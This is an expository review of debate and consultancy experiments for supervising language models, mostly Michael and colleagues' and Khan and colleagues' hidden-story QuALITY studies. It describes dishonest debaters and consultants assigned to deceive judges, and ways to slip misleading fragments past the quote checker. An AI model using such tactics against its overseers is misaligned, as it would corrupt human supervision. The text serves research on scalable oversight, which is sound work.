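A debate in the style of Michael and colleagues or Khan and colleagues begins with choosing a story. Both groups used science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright texts. Most of the stories in Khan and colleagues' set date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few human judges would have read them, and because they are fiction, general knowledge helps little. However, Michael and colleagues warn that the stories are probably in GPT-4's training data, which does not matter when GPT-4 debates but could let it answer from memory when it judges. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested their model judges on the questions alone.

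The next step is to choose a question that hurried readers mostly got wrong and unhurried readers all got right. Khan and colleagues used only questions that the unhurried readers also agreed were answerable and unambiguous, and rated as needing some context from the story. The person who wrote the question also had to have marked the same answer as correct. For human judges, the researchers removed questions that made no sense with two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They also never gave a judge two questions about the same story, since the first debate would have revealed part of it. That left 200 questions for the experiments with people.

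These filters are strict, but they rest on few readers. For 59% of the questions in Michael and colleagues' sample, only three people had answered without a time limit, and for the rest, five had. Some doubtful questions got through, and the debaters, who had read the stories, later rated the official answer as completely arguable in 10% of cases and as more or less wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimate from this that even an ideal judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

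Each QuALITY question has four options, but a debate uses only the right answer and the *best distractor*, the wrong option that careful readers most often picked as the most tempting. The two can be close. In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, one question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off a group of people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the distractor is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

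The experimenters then assign the sides at random. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to lie. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers instead because they wanted to test whether a judge can tell the right answer from the wrong one, which requires a debater on each side. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters nearly identical instructions. A special prompt for the dishonest debater might have made its style recognisable, and in real use nobody would know which debater should receive it.

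Both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Michael and colleagues found in pilots that this stops whoever goes first from framing the whole debate. It also makes lying harder, because the dishonest debater has to invent a convincing account before finding out what the honest one will say. The judge sees neither statement until both are in, so a slow reply cannot reveal who is lying.

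In Khan and colleagues' study, each debating model first plans in notes that the judge never sees. In the main experiments, it then writes 16 versions of its argument. Another model, which, like the judge, has not seen the story, picks the version most likely to persuade a judge.

In the alien-ship example, both writers quoted the machine's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The honest writer took it as a statement of the ship's purpose, while the dishonest writer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of people who employ bounty hunters. The honest writer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with access to the story could check this by searching for the term, but the judge in a hidden-text debate can only notice that the dishonest writer has not quoted any mention of them.

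### Checking the quotes

Before the judge reads an argument, software checks its quotes. Khan and colleagues' program converts the quote and the story to lower case, strips out punctuation and looks for an exact match. It marks the quote as verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. It does not check words in ordinary quotation marks without the special marker. Model judges are told to trust only verified quotes. Radhakrishnan used a similar check, strict enough that an innocent copying error made a quote unverified. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, verified quotes were highlighted in yellow, and a side panel listed them in story order so that the judge could see how they fitted together.

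The design depends on this check. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a liar could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not tell.

A match proves only that the words are in the story. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the engine was safe." A debater could quote "the engine was safe" and the program would verify it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also verify a question that a debater had turned into a statement. The opponent has to catch such tricks. In the alien-ship example, the honest side's rebuttal quoted the machine's remark that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you", which fits badly with the claim about bounty hunters.

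Length limits keep debaters from showing the judge the whole text by quoting it. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 250 characters of quotes per turn. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Khan and colleagues instead limited the word count of arguments, mainly because model judges tend to favour longer ones. Their program rejected drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, and cut overlong drafts down if too few met the limit. Radhakrishnan set no limit on quoting and watched for attempts to quote whole passages, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

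### Later rounds and the verdict

After the openings, Khan and colleagues' debaters write two more rounds, again simultaneously, with the previous rounds in front of them. They are prompted to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's case and to look for quotes that disprove it. Michael and colleagues' debaters take turns instead, because the judge can follow an exchange more easily when each debater answers the previous speech.

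The judge takes part in Michael and colleagues' debates. Before the opening statements, the judge states how likely each answer seems. After each round, the judge gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see, and asks questions or demands evidence. Michael and colleagues had also tried debates without a participating judge, which ended when both debaters agreed to stop. These often ended too early because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how clear the case was to someone who didn't. Khan and colleagues ran both kinds. In one, the human judge read a finished transcript, and in the other, the judge could comment between rounds.

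At the end of each debate in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a human judge gave a confidence between 5% and 95%, while a model judge wrote out its reasoning and named an answer. Models tend to favour answers in a particular position, so each model judge read every debate twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

Michael and colleagues asked judges to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges did not have to rule against a debater caught in a lie, as Irving and colleagues' proposal would require. That rule makes sense if debaters are perfect, because a perfect honest debater would never say anything false. But the honest debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment sometimes misread the story, and the rule would have punished them for it. Judges still tended to turn strongly against anyone who told an obvious lie.

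The judge also considers the entire transcript when reaching a verdict. In the original theory, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge decides only that point. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues required this, so their judges had to weigh several quotes and arguments together.

### How the judge's score works

Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. The score for one debate is

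log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero, for complete certainty in the right answer without continuing. A judge who stays at 50% and never continues scores −1.

Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the right answer after the openings. Stopping there would score log₂(0.8), or about −0.32. If the judge continues twice and reaches 95%, the score is log₂(0.95) − 0.10, or about −0.17, so the extra rounds raised the score. But if the judge is misled into being 95% sure of the wrong answer, p is 0.05 and the score is about −4.42.

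This heavy penalty for confident mistakes makes it best to report honest probabilities. A judge who is 80% sure and says so averages −0.72, before any deduction for extra rounds. Claiming to be 95% sure would lower the average to −0.92, and claiming 60% would lower it to −0.85. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

The penalty of 0.05 per extra round is meant to stop judges from waiting until they have seen the whole story. At 500 characters of quotes per round, revealing an average story would take about 56 rounds. A judge would lose 2.75 points for the 55 decisions to continue, far more than the one point lost by guessing at the start. Over a few rounds, the penalty is mild. A judge who is 90% sure can expect to score −0.47, and one who is 92% sure −0.40, so a round that adds those two percentage points of justified confidence raises the expected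 score by more than the penalty. Judges still often stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because judging another round takes time and effort that the formula leaves out.

Each debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. There is no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise argue badly to finish sooner. Unlike the game in the original proposal, this scoring rule is not zero-sum. If the judge's probability for one answer rises from 50% to 95%, the debater defending it gains 0.93 points and the opponent loses 3.32. In theory, this gives a debater with a weak case a reason to keep the judge in doubt rather than risk a bold lie that might fail.

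### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy* to find out whether the second debater adds anything, and Khan and colleagues adopted the comparison. In consultancy, the judge sees the question and both answers but talks to only one expert, the consultant, who has read the story. The consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge does not know whether it is correct. The judge and consultant take turns until the judge decides, or for three rounds in Khan and colleagues' version.

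A consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge receives about the same amount of material per round in both procedures. The consultant's limit was 1,500 characters, including 500 of quotes, in Michael and colleagues' experiment and 300 words in Khan and colleagues'. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy twice on every question, with the consultant arguing for a different answer each time, and averaged the judge's accuracy over the two runs.

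Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person also rates a single system without hearing from an opponent. But a consultant assigned the wrong answer tries to deceive the person from the start. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might be right more than half the time, which makes consultancy easier for debate to outperform than an ordinary assistant would be.

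With no opponent to produce the missing evidence, the judge has to get it from the consultant. In Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions, participants worked out tactics for both sides. A dishonest consultant asked for evidence supporting the other answer can reply that the story contains none. Judges learned to ask instead for the text around a quote, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had avoided, and then to make the consultant explain them.

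## How accurate judges became in hidden-text debates

Most of the early evidence that debate helps a judge who cannot see the text comes from two studies. Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023, and Khan and colleagues used language models a few months later. In both studies, human judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. The models in these studies, chiefly GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old.

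### People as debaters

The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' study were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They took part in 413 sessions of four kinds. A person judged every session, but in two of the four kinds GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

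| Session | Number | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotes per round, in characters | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges did better than the 50% expected from guessing in every kind of session, so they learned something from each. With human debaters, they were right 84% of the time, 8.5 points below the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated was the highest accuracy possible given the flaws in the questions.

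The difference in judge accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The published figures are consistent with 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If one more debate verdict had been wrong, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06.

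The sessions were also spread unevenly over time. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the team devised consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and some participants left or joined in between. It is unclear which procedure this favoured. The debates include the group's earliest attempts, when nobody had much practice, but when the consultancies began, the participants were experienced at judging debates and still learning how to question a consultant. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences in skill between judges, the p-value rose slightly, to 0.0487.

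Debates were more accurate than consultancies, though they were about two thirds as long and revealed less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Human consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, yet their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges give some weight to a debater's unsupported claim if the opponent fails to refute it, but almost none to a consultant's, so the consultant has to keep producing quotes.

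The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Judges averaged above −1, the score for guessing at the start, only in debates between people. The penalty for extra rounds explains a small part of this, and overconfidence explains more. A judge who was right in 74% of four-round consultancies and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.98. The actual average was −1.24, because some judges were very sure of the wrong answer. Judges in all four kinds of session were overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more. In debates between people, even verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

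### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it worse at answering the opponent's arguments.

GPT-4 was also worse than humans at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues think that clumsy lies revealed when the consultant was dishonest, whereas an honest consultant never gives such a clear signal, so the judge may keep doubting it.

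"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" concludes that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. When people replaced GPT-4 as the debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. This matches what the theory of debate predicts, but the samples are too small to establish it, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result.

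*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's ten-point advantage among people also depends on consultants being wrong half the time. Since judges were right in 60% of sessions with a dishonest human consultant and 74% overall, they must have been right in roughly 88% of sessions with an honest one. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy if the consultant were honest about 86% of the time. Less honesty would probably be enough if judges knew how reliable the consultant was and could adjust their trust.

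### Why judges chose wrongly

Judges reached the wrong verdict in 24 human debates and 25 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues read them all and labelled each with every cause that seemed to apply.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use an important piece of evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge ended the debate immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Requiring judges to wait one more round would prevent the last two errors.

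Consultancies failed mainly for a different reason. In 52% of the failures, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with more skilled consultants and longer texts, but they expect the most common error in debates to become rarer as honest debaters improve.

These percentages represent only 11 of the failed debates (46%) and 13 of the failed consultancies (52%). The forecast for debate also assumes that honest debaters gain at least as much from extra skill as dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that those in their experiment may have missed lies that would have worked. Transcripts don't show these missed lies, so a researcher would have to invent one, then guess whether the judge would have accepted it and whether the honest debater would have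 had a reply.

Some of the shortfall came from differences between individual judges. The two best judged a total of 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and every judge in the better half reached at least 90% accuracy.

### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, for both debaters and the consultant. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and whose written explanations were good. They ignored accuracy when choosing judges, because overseers of a superhuman system would have no answer key. The judges got feedback while practising on easier questions, but none afterwards.

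The main test produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate had the advantage both when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could comment between rounds, though the evidence was weaker in the second case (p = 0.048). The test produced far more verdicts than the earlier study, but they covered a narrow set of questions.

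Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Guessing would produce 50%, so the wording of some answers may have given judges a hint. The 60% figure comes from a separate run with 24 other questions, held three weeks after the main test began, so the 28-point gain compares different sets of questions.

The best model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with the question alone. It reached 92.5% when it could read the whole story. People and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same 47 questions without seeing the story, so the 12-point gap between them in debate must reflect how well they weighed the arguments. The judge's ability therefore mattered a good deal, even though the experiment was built around missing information.

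Weaker model judges gained less from debate. According to Dan Valentine, it helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave GPT-3.5 no clear benefit. The team also gave GPT-4 the transcripts from Michael and colleagues' sessions between people. GPT-4 was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies, and it agreed with the human judges much more often on the debates. This test differs from a live debate because the people who wrote those arguments were trying to persuade a person and had no reason to look for tricks that work on a model.

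### Confidence and mistakes in the second study

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates tended to be underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues found overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale. The confidence of Khan and colleagues' human judges still helped identify correct verdicts. Of the verdicts they gave after reading a finished debate, 65% had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Combining the verdicts of several judges, giving more weight to the more confident ones, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Model judges were consistently overconfident.

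Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 mistakes, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose its quotes badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26% the honest debater did not respond properly to its opponent, and in 26%, including some of the same debates, the right answer was difficult to show with quotes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the dishonest consultant.

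Although their debaters were very different, both teams found that judges typically failed because they never saw a decisive passage in the text. Neither team often recorded a judge who read the passage attentively but could not understand it, which is the failure one would expect if judges lacked ability instead of information.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues also asked whether debate would keep working as debaters became more persuasive. They varied the debaters' strength mainly by changing N in *best-of-N* selection, where a second model picks each argument from N drafts.

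The debater first writes its drafts with the model's randomness turned up so that they differ. The selecting model then reads each draft as part of the debate, with a stock sentence in place of the opponent's statement because the opponent is writing at the same time. It estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer, and the draft with the highest probability goes to the judge. In a published example with two drafts, the probabilities were 99.98% and about 95%. Almost any argument looks convincing beside an empty reply, so the choice can depend on small differences.

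The selecting model doesn't use the answer key. It favors convincing drafts whether their answers are right or wrong, as training a model to win debates would. Valentine considers best-of-N a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of such training, and expects real training to push debaters much further.

Choosing among several drafts clearly helped weak models. When GPT-3.5-Turbo picked its arguments from 16 drafts, it beat the same model with a single draft in 77% of debates before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. But GPT-4-Turbo did no better with 32 drafts than with 16. Khan's team also had a critic with access to the story suggest improvements, which the debater used to rewrite its argument. This helped less than writing more drafts.

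### Rating the debaters

To compare these debaters, Khan and colleagues used *Elo ratings*, a system devised for chess that turns wins and losses into a single number for each player. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings mean an expected win rate of 50%, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the team set Claude 2.1 with a single draft at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts averaged 141 across three model judges, so it should beat single-draft Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates.

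The ratings came from a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of drafting and rewriting. The team paired debaters with similar records for four rounds, which took 40 matches instead of the 190 needed for every possible pairing. Each match covered 291 questions, and each debater argued both sides of every question so that neither benefited from having easier answers to defend. The team then chose the ratings whose predicted win rates were closest to the actual ones.

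An overall rating measures only how persuasive a debater is, whether or not its answer is right. The experimenters had the answer key, so they could also calculate two separate ratings for each debater, one for when it defended the right answer and one for when it defended the wrong answer. The difference between the two is the advantage of defending the right answer. Under the Elo formula, if that advantage is 200 points, a judge who watches two copies of the same debater will choose correctly 76% of the time.

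### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Accuracy also rose with debater rating when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo throughout.

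This was the most encouraging result in either study because it bears directly on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If developers can make debaters more persuasive without an answer key, and judges become more accurate as a result, then training models to win debates might also make them more truthful. Khan and colleagues call the finding weak evidence for the claim. Valentine adds that they tested the trend only on QuALITY and would like to see it repeated elsewhere. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues later found a weaker trend on a wider range of tasks.

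In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive. Consultants defending the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness than those defending the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because developers had trained the models to give helpful and honest answers, so the models were already good at arguing for the truth and had more room to improve at deception.

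Part of this decline follows from arithmetic. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about both studies, Julian Michael points out that the second study's model judge was far too easily persuaded, siding with the consultant about 90% of the time. Because the consultant was wrong in half of the sessions, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time. Even if it agrees with every honest consultant, it must also agree with 80% of the dishonest ones to reach 90% overall. If it always agrees, its accuracy is exactly 50%. So as a consultant persuades a gullible judge more often, accuracy moves towards 50%, whether the consultant is better at arguing for true answers or false ones. Debate has no such limit, because one side's win is always the other's loss. Michael adds that in a follow-up study with trained debaters and a better calibrated judge, accuracy still rose with debater strength.

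### Where the pattern weakened

In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the debaters' drafts and judged the debates, so the arguments had already been filtered by the model they were meant to persuade. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with drafts selected by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. The team had reused the ratings from the original tournament, so some of the weakening may come from changes in the debaters' actual strength. GPT-4-Base was also a poor selector because it was strongly biased towards answers in one position.

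The trend is less certain for human judges. Khan and colleagues ran several smaller trials with people before the main test. In the first, GPT-4 wrote a single draft of each argument. In later trials, various models selected each argument from up to 16 drafts. People who judged finished debates were between 86% and 92% accurate in all of these trials and in the main test. There is no sign that selecting more persuasive drafts from GPT-4 made people more accurate, although the questions changed each time, which could hide a modest effect.

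In a further trial with 32 questions, people judged debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60), less accurately than in any of the trials with GPT-4. Their accuracy was about the same with both weaker models, even though these were 139 points apart and Claude 2.1 was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and language models find different things persuasive. If so, ratings based on model judges do not reliably predict how a debater will affect people.

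The first of those trials also helps explain why Michael and colleagues' earlier study found no benefit from debate with GPT-4. Both teams used the same long-context version of the model, and neither selected among drafts, but judges were right 78% of the time in the earlier study and at least 86% of the time in Khan and colleagues'. Khan and colleagues had written more elaborate prompts, recruited different judges and filtered their questions more strictly. In a small replication for a course on AI alignment, Anthony Fleming also found that debate could help without selection for persuasiveness.

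Longer debates did not help either. Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debate for up to six rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo judges remained about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo judges became markedly less accurate after the second round. Model judges did best with one or two rounds. A one-round debate contains no rebuttal, since both sides open simultaneously. If model judges do as well without rebuttals, most of what they gain must come from seeing both sides' opening cases, including the quotes. Khan and colleagues suspect that later rounds would help more if honest debaters found better quotes for them.

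They were more surprised that people were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or could question the debaters after each round, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. When a model asked the questions, accuracy fell. Michael and colleagues made the judge's participation central to their design, but they ran no main condition without it, so their results cannot show whether it helped.

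### What the researchers said the gap represented

Both teams described the judge's disadvantage as narrow. Michael and colleagues wrote that they addressed only "a limited notion of expertise gap". They thought that hiding the whole story from the judge, rather than allowing a skim as Parrish and colleagues had, came closer to the situation of someone judging far more knowledgeable systems. But they did not test judges with firm views, or questions about politics and ethics. They also expected some questions to lead both sides to arguments too complicated for any judge. They hoped a judge would then report being unsure, but conceded that their own judges' overconfidence made this doubtful.

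Khan and colleagues warn that future models may be better at reasoning or at some other skill. Their debaters had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so the researchers did not know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. They also doubted that verified quotes would cover knowledge a model absorbed in training.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a later paper that uses the same hidden-text debates and the same measures of win rate and accuracy, argues that a judge who sees only the transcript must rely on the quality of the arguments, so the result depends more on reasoning skill. The two error analyses give limited support for this. Honest debaters most often lacked skill in finding the right passage, which takes careful reading and some judgement about what the other side will say, but little of the long reasoning that a judge would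 struggle to follow.

Carro and colleagues prefer to vary the judge's general ability, but they accept that every way of creating the gap has its own limitations. Khan's team had reached a similar view by the time it presented its paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024. The first next step it listed was to move from information asymmetry to capability asymmetry.

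## How much of the gain comes from quoted evidence

A debate about a hidden story might help the judge by supplying facts from the story and by helping the judge work out what those facts mean. If debate mostly supplies facts, the gains in hidden-text experiments are weak evidence that debate would help a judge who already has the facts but cannot interpret them.

### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

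Khan and colleagues separated the effect of quotes from the effect of arguments by changing what their debaters could write. Debaters could only quote the story in one version, could only argue in their own words in another, and did both in the standard version. GPT-4-Turbo debated and judged, with each argument or set of quotes selected from 16 drafts. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues describe accuracy with quotes alone as "much higher" than with both. The three versions ranked in the same order in consultancy.

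Their explanation is that free prose helps the liar, because a debater who can only quote has to mislead by leaving things out, while one who writes freely can also misdescribe the story. They kept free-prose arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read and the format is closer to how people use language models.

The result fits earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which excerpts helped human judges but arguments had no clear effect. Elasky and colleagues also conclude from hidden-passage experiments that some of debate's gains come from retrieving evidence rather than better checking.

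But the comparison leaves open whether arguments help a judge. When the story is hidden, much of what a debater writes is a claim about the plot that the judge cannot check. The version with arguments alone therefore tested how well a judge handles such claims, and only indirectly whether reasoning helps. A direct test of reasoning would give the judge the facts from the start. The comparison also had no human judges. People judged the standard debates 12 points more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo did, so arguments may lower their accuracy less, or even raise it.

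The debate may still have helped even when quotes alone were enough, because two opponents chose the quotes and each had a reason to show what the other left out. In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues could measure the value of having opponents choose the evidence because they also gave the judge random pixels. A similar test with a story would give the judge random excerpts, or excerpts that a search program had picked for the question. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much two opponents add beyond an ordinary search.

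Human judges also said they depended on quotes. After an early trial, 16 of Khan and colleagues' 21 judges answered a questionnaire, and 81% of those 16 said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round. The trial took place before the team set any word limits, and people are not always right about what persuaded them.

The causes of wrong verdicts are more direct evidence of how much quotes matter. Poor choice of quotes was the most common fault in Khan and colleagues' failed debates, while the judge made an invalid logical step in only 2% of them. This is partly because the researchers picked questions that any careful reader could answer. Errors in the judge's thinking were more common in Michael and colleagues' debates between people. The dishonest debater exploited the judge's false intuition in 29% of the failed debates, and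 the judge misunderstood the question in 17%.

The amount of quoted text does not explain debate's advantage over consultancy, since human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did. Michael and colleagues also measured how much judges learned per round in bits, where a judge who goes from 50% to complete certainty in the right answer gains one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates and 0.01 in consultancies. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so part of the difference comes from consultancies that left the judge sure of the wrong answer. Still, it matters which passages the judge sees, and an opponent seems to improve the selection.

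Quotes also complicate the finding that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters more often made quotes up. Choosing among several drafts raised the number of verified quotes for every model. Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive debater. Selecting for persuasiveness may therefore have favored the truth partly because the judges had been told to trust only checked quotes. The same selection might not favor the truth where no program can check the evidence.

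### Performance gap recovered

Khan and colleagues summarize debate's benefit with a measure called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% if debate does no better than the judge alone, and 100% if it does as well as giving the judge the story. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, was right 48% of the time alone, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the story. Debate therefore gained 27.6 of a possible 44.5 points, a PGR of 62%. Consultancy, with 54% accuracy, had a PGR of only about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues put debate's PGR at about 60%.

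How much of the gap between unaided human judges and people who can read the text was closed by debate depends on how accurate those readers are, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. They cite an earlier result in which readers with the text got 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right, and treat it as a lower bound because their own questions were less ambiguous. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone and 88% with debate. Debate therefore closed 97% of the gap if readers would score 89%, or 70% if careful readers would get every question right.

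A PGR of 100% would mean that GPT-4-Turbo had reached 92.5%, the accuracy it already achieves when given the story. PGR therefore measures how much of the missing information the judge recovered, not whether it became more capable. When nothing is hidden, the judge has the text even without a debate, so the two accuracies in the denominator are equal and the formula divides by zero. A version for capability gaps would need a different ceiling, such as the accuracy of the stronger model arguing the case.

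Khan and colleagues borrowed the measure from research on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The ceiling in that research is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, so the gap reflects a difference in capability. In a hidden-text debate, the same formula measures a gap in access to the text, so percentages from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable.

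Khan and colleagues gave several models the same transcripts to judge, and the more capable models recovered more of their own gap. This shows that judging a debate takes skill, but it doesn't show that judges get that skill from the debate.

Carro and colleagues offer a related explanation for why language models gained from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments but mostly not in their own. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better when given the article than when they relied on a debate about it without seeing the text.

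### Evidence that the judge can trust

The low accuracy with arguments alone supports Khan and colleagues' warning that, without a quote-checker, a liar could invent a rival story. Even with the checker, their model judges sometimes accepted quotes marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

They expect useful forms of debate in other fields to need some equivalent of quoted evidence. Debaters might run simulations to support a mathematical argument, or cite experimental data in physics. They leave open whether the method would work when the evidence is much longer than a short story, such as when debaters quote the published literature on a scientific question.

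Substitutes for quote-checking, such as simulations and experiments, would help a judge less than a quote-checker does for a story. A quote-checker can settle whether a sentence appears in the text, and for most QuALITY questions a reader who sees the right sentences can work out the answer. But a simulation depends on its assumptions, and two sound experiments can support different conclusions. Verification would establish that such evidence is genuine, but the judge would still have to decide how much it proves.

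### When the judge can check only a few claims

A small experiment varied the judge's access to facts separately from the judge's size. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, history and unresolved problems, and 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Each question required combining several facts, and the answers left some room for doubt. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economic position relative to its rival's.

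Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the description and debated each question for three rounds. The experimenter ran three debates per question, 318 in all. The judge was either the same 70B model or Llama 3 8B, a much smaller one. The judge could not see the description and had no quote-checker, but it could submit a limited number of the debaters' claims to another copy of the 70B model that had the description. This checker labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the text.

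| Claims the judge could check | Debates won by the liar, 70B judge | Debates won by the liar, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | Not tested |

Limited checking made both judges worse. The 70B judge chose the wrong answer in 6 of 318 debates with no checks and in 30 with two checks. The increase is less certain for the 8B judge, especially with a single check, where it was nine debates. The perfect result with 20 checks is weak evidence that more checking helps, because at the error rate without checks, one would expect less than one mistake in 39 debates.

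The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the checker rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater that the judge had submitted. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have replied that the text did not address the claim, but it answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable.

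The 8B judge more often made the opposite mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received confirmation and concluded that this debater was right. Verified quotes carry the same risk, since a debater can quote a real sentence that has little to do with the question. But Khan and colleagues' program makes no errors of interpretation, and it checks every marked quote instead of the few that a judge picks.

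The judge's size mattered more than its access to the checker. Replacing the 70B judge with the 8B one, with no checks in either case, raised the liar's share of wins by almost 17 percentage points. Changing the number of checks never shifted that share by more than ten points with either judge. However, this does not show how a capability gap affects debate in general, because the 8B model may be too weak to judge such debates, whoever is arguing.

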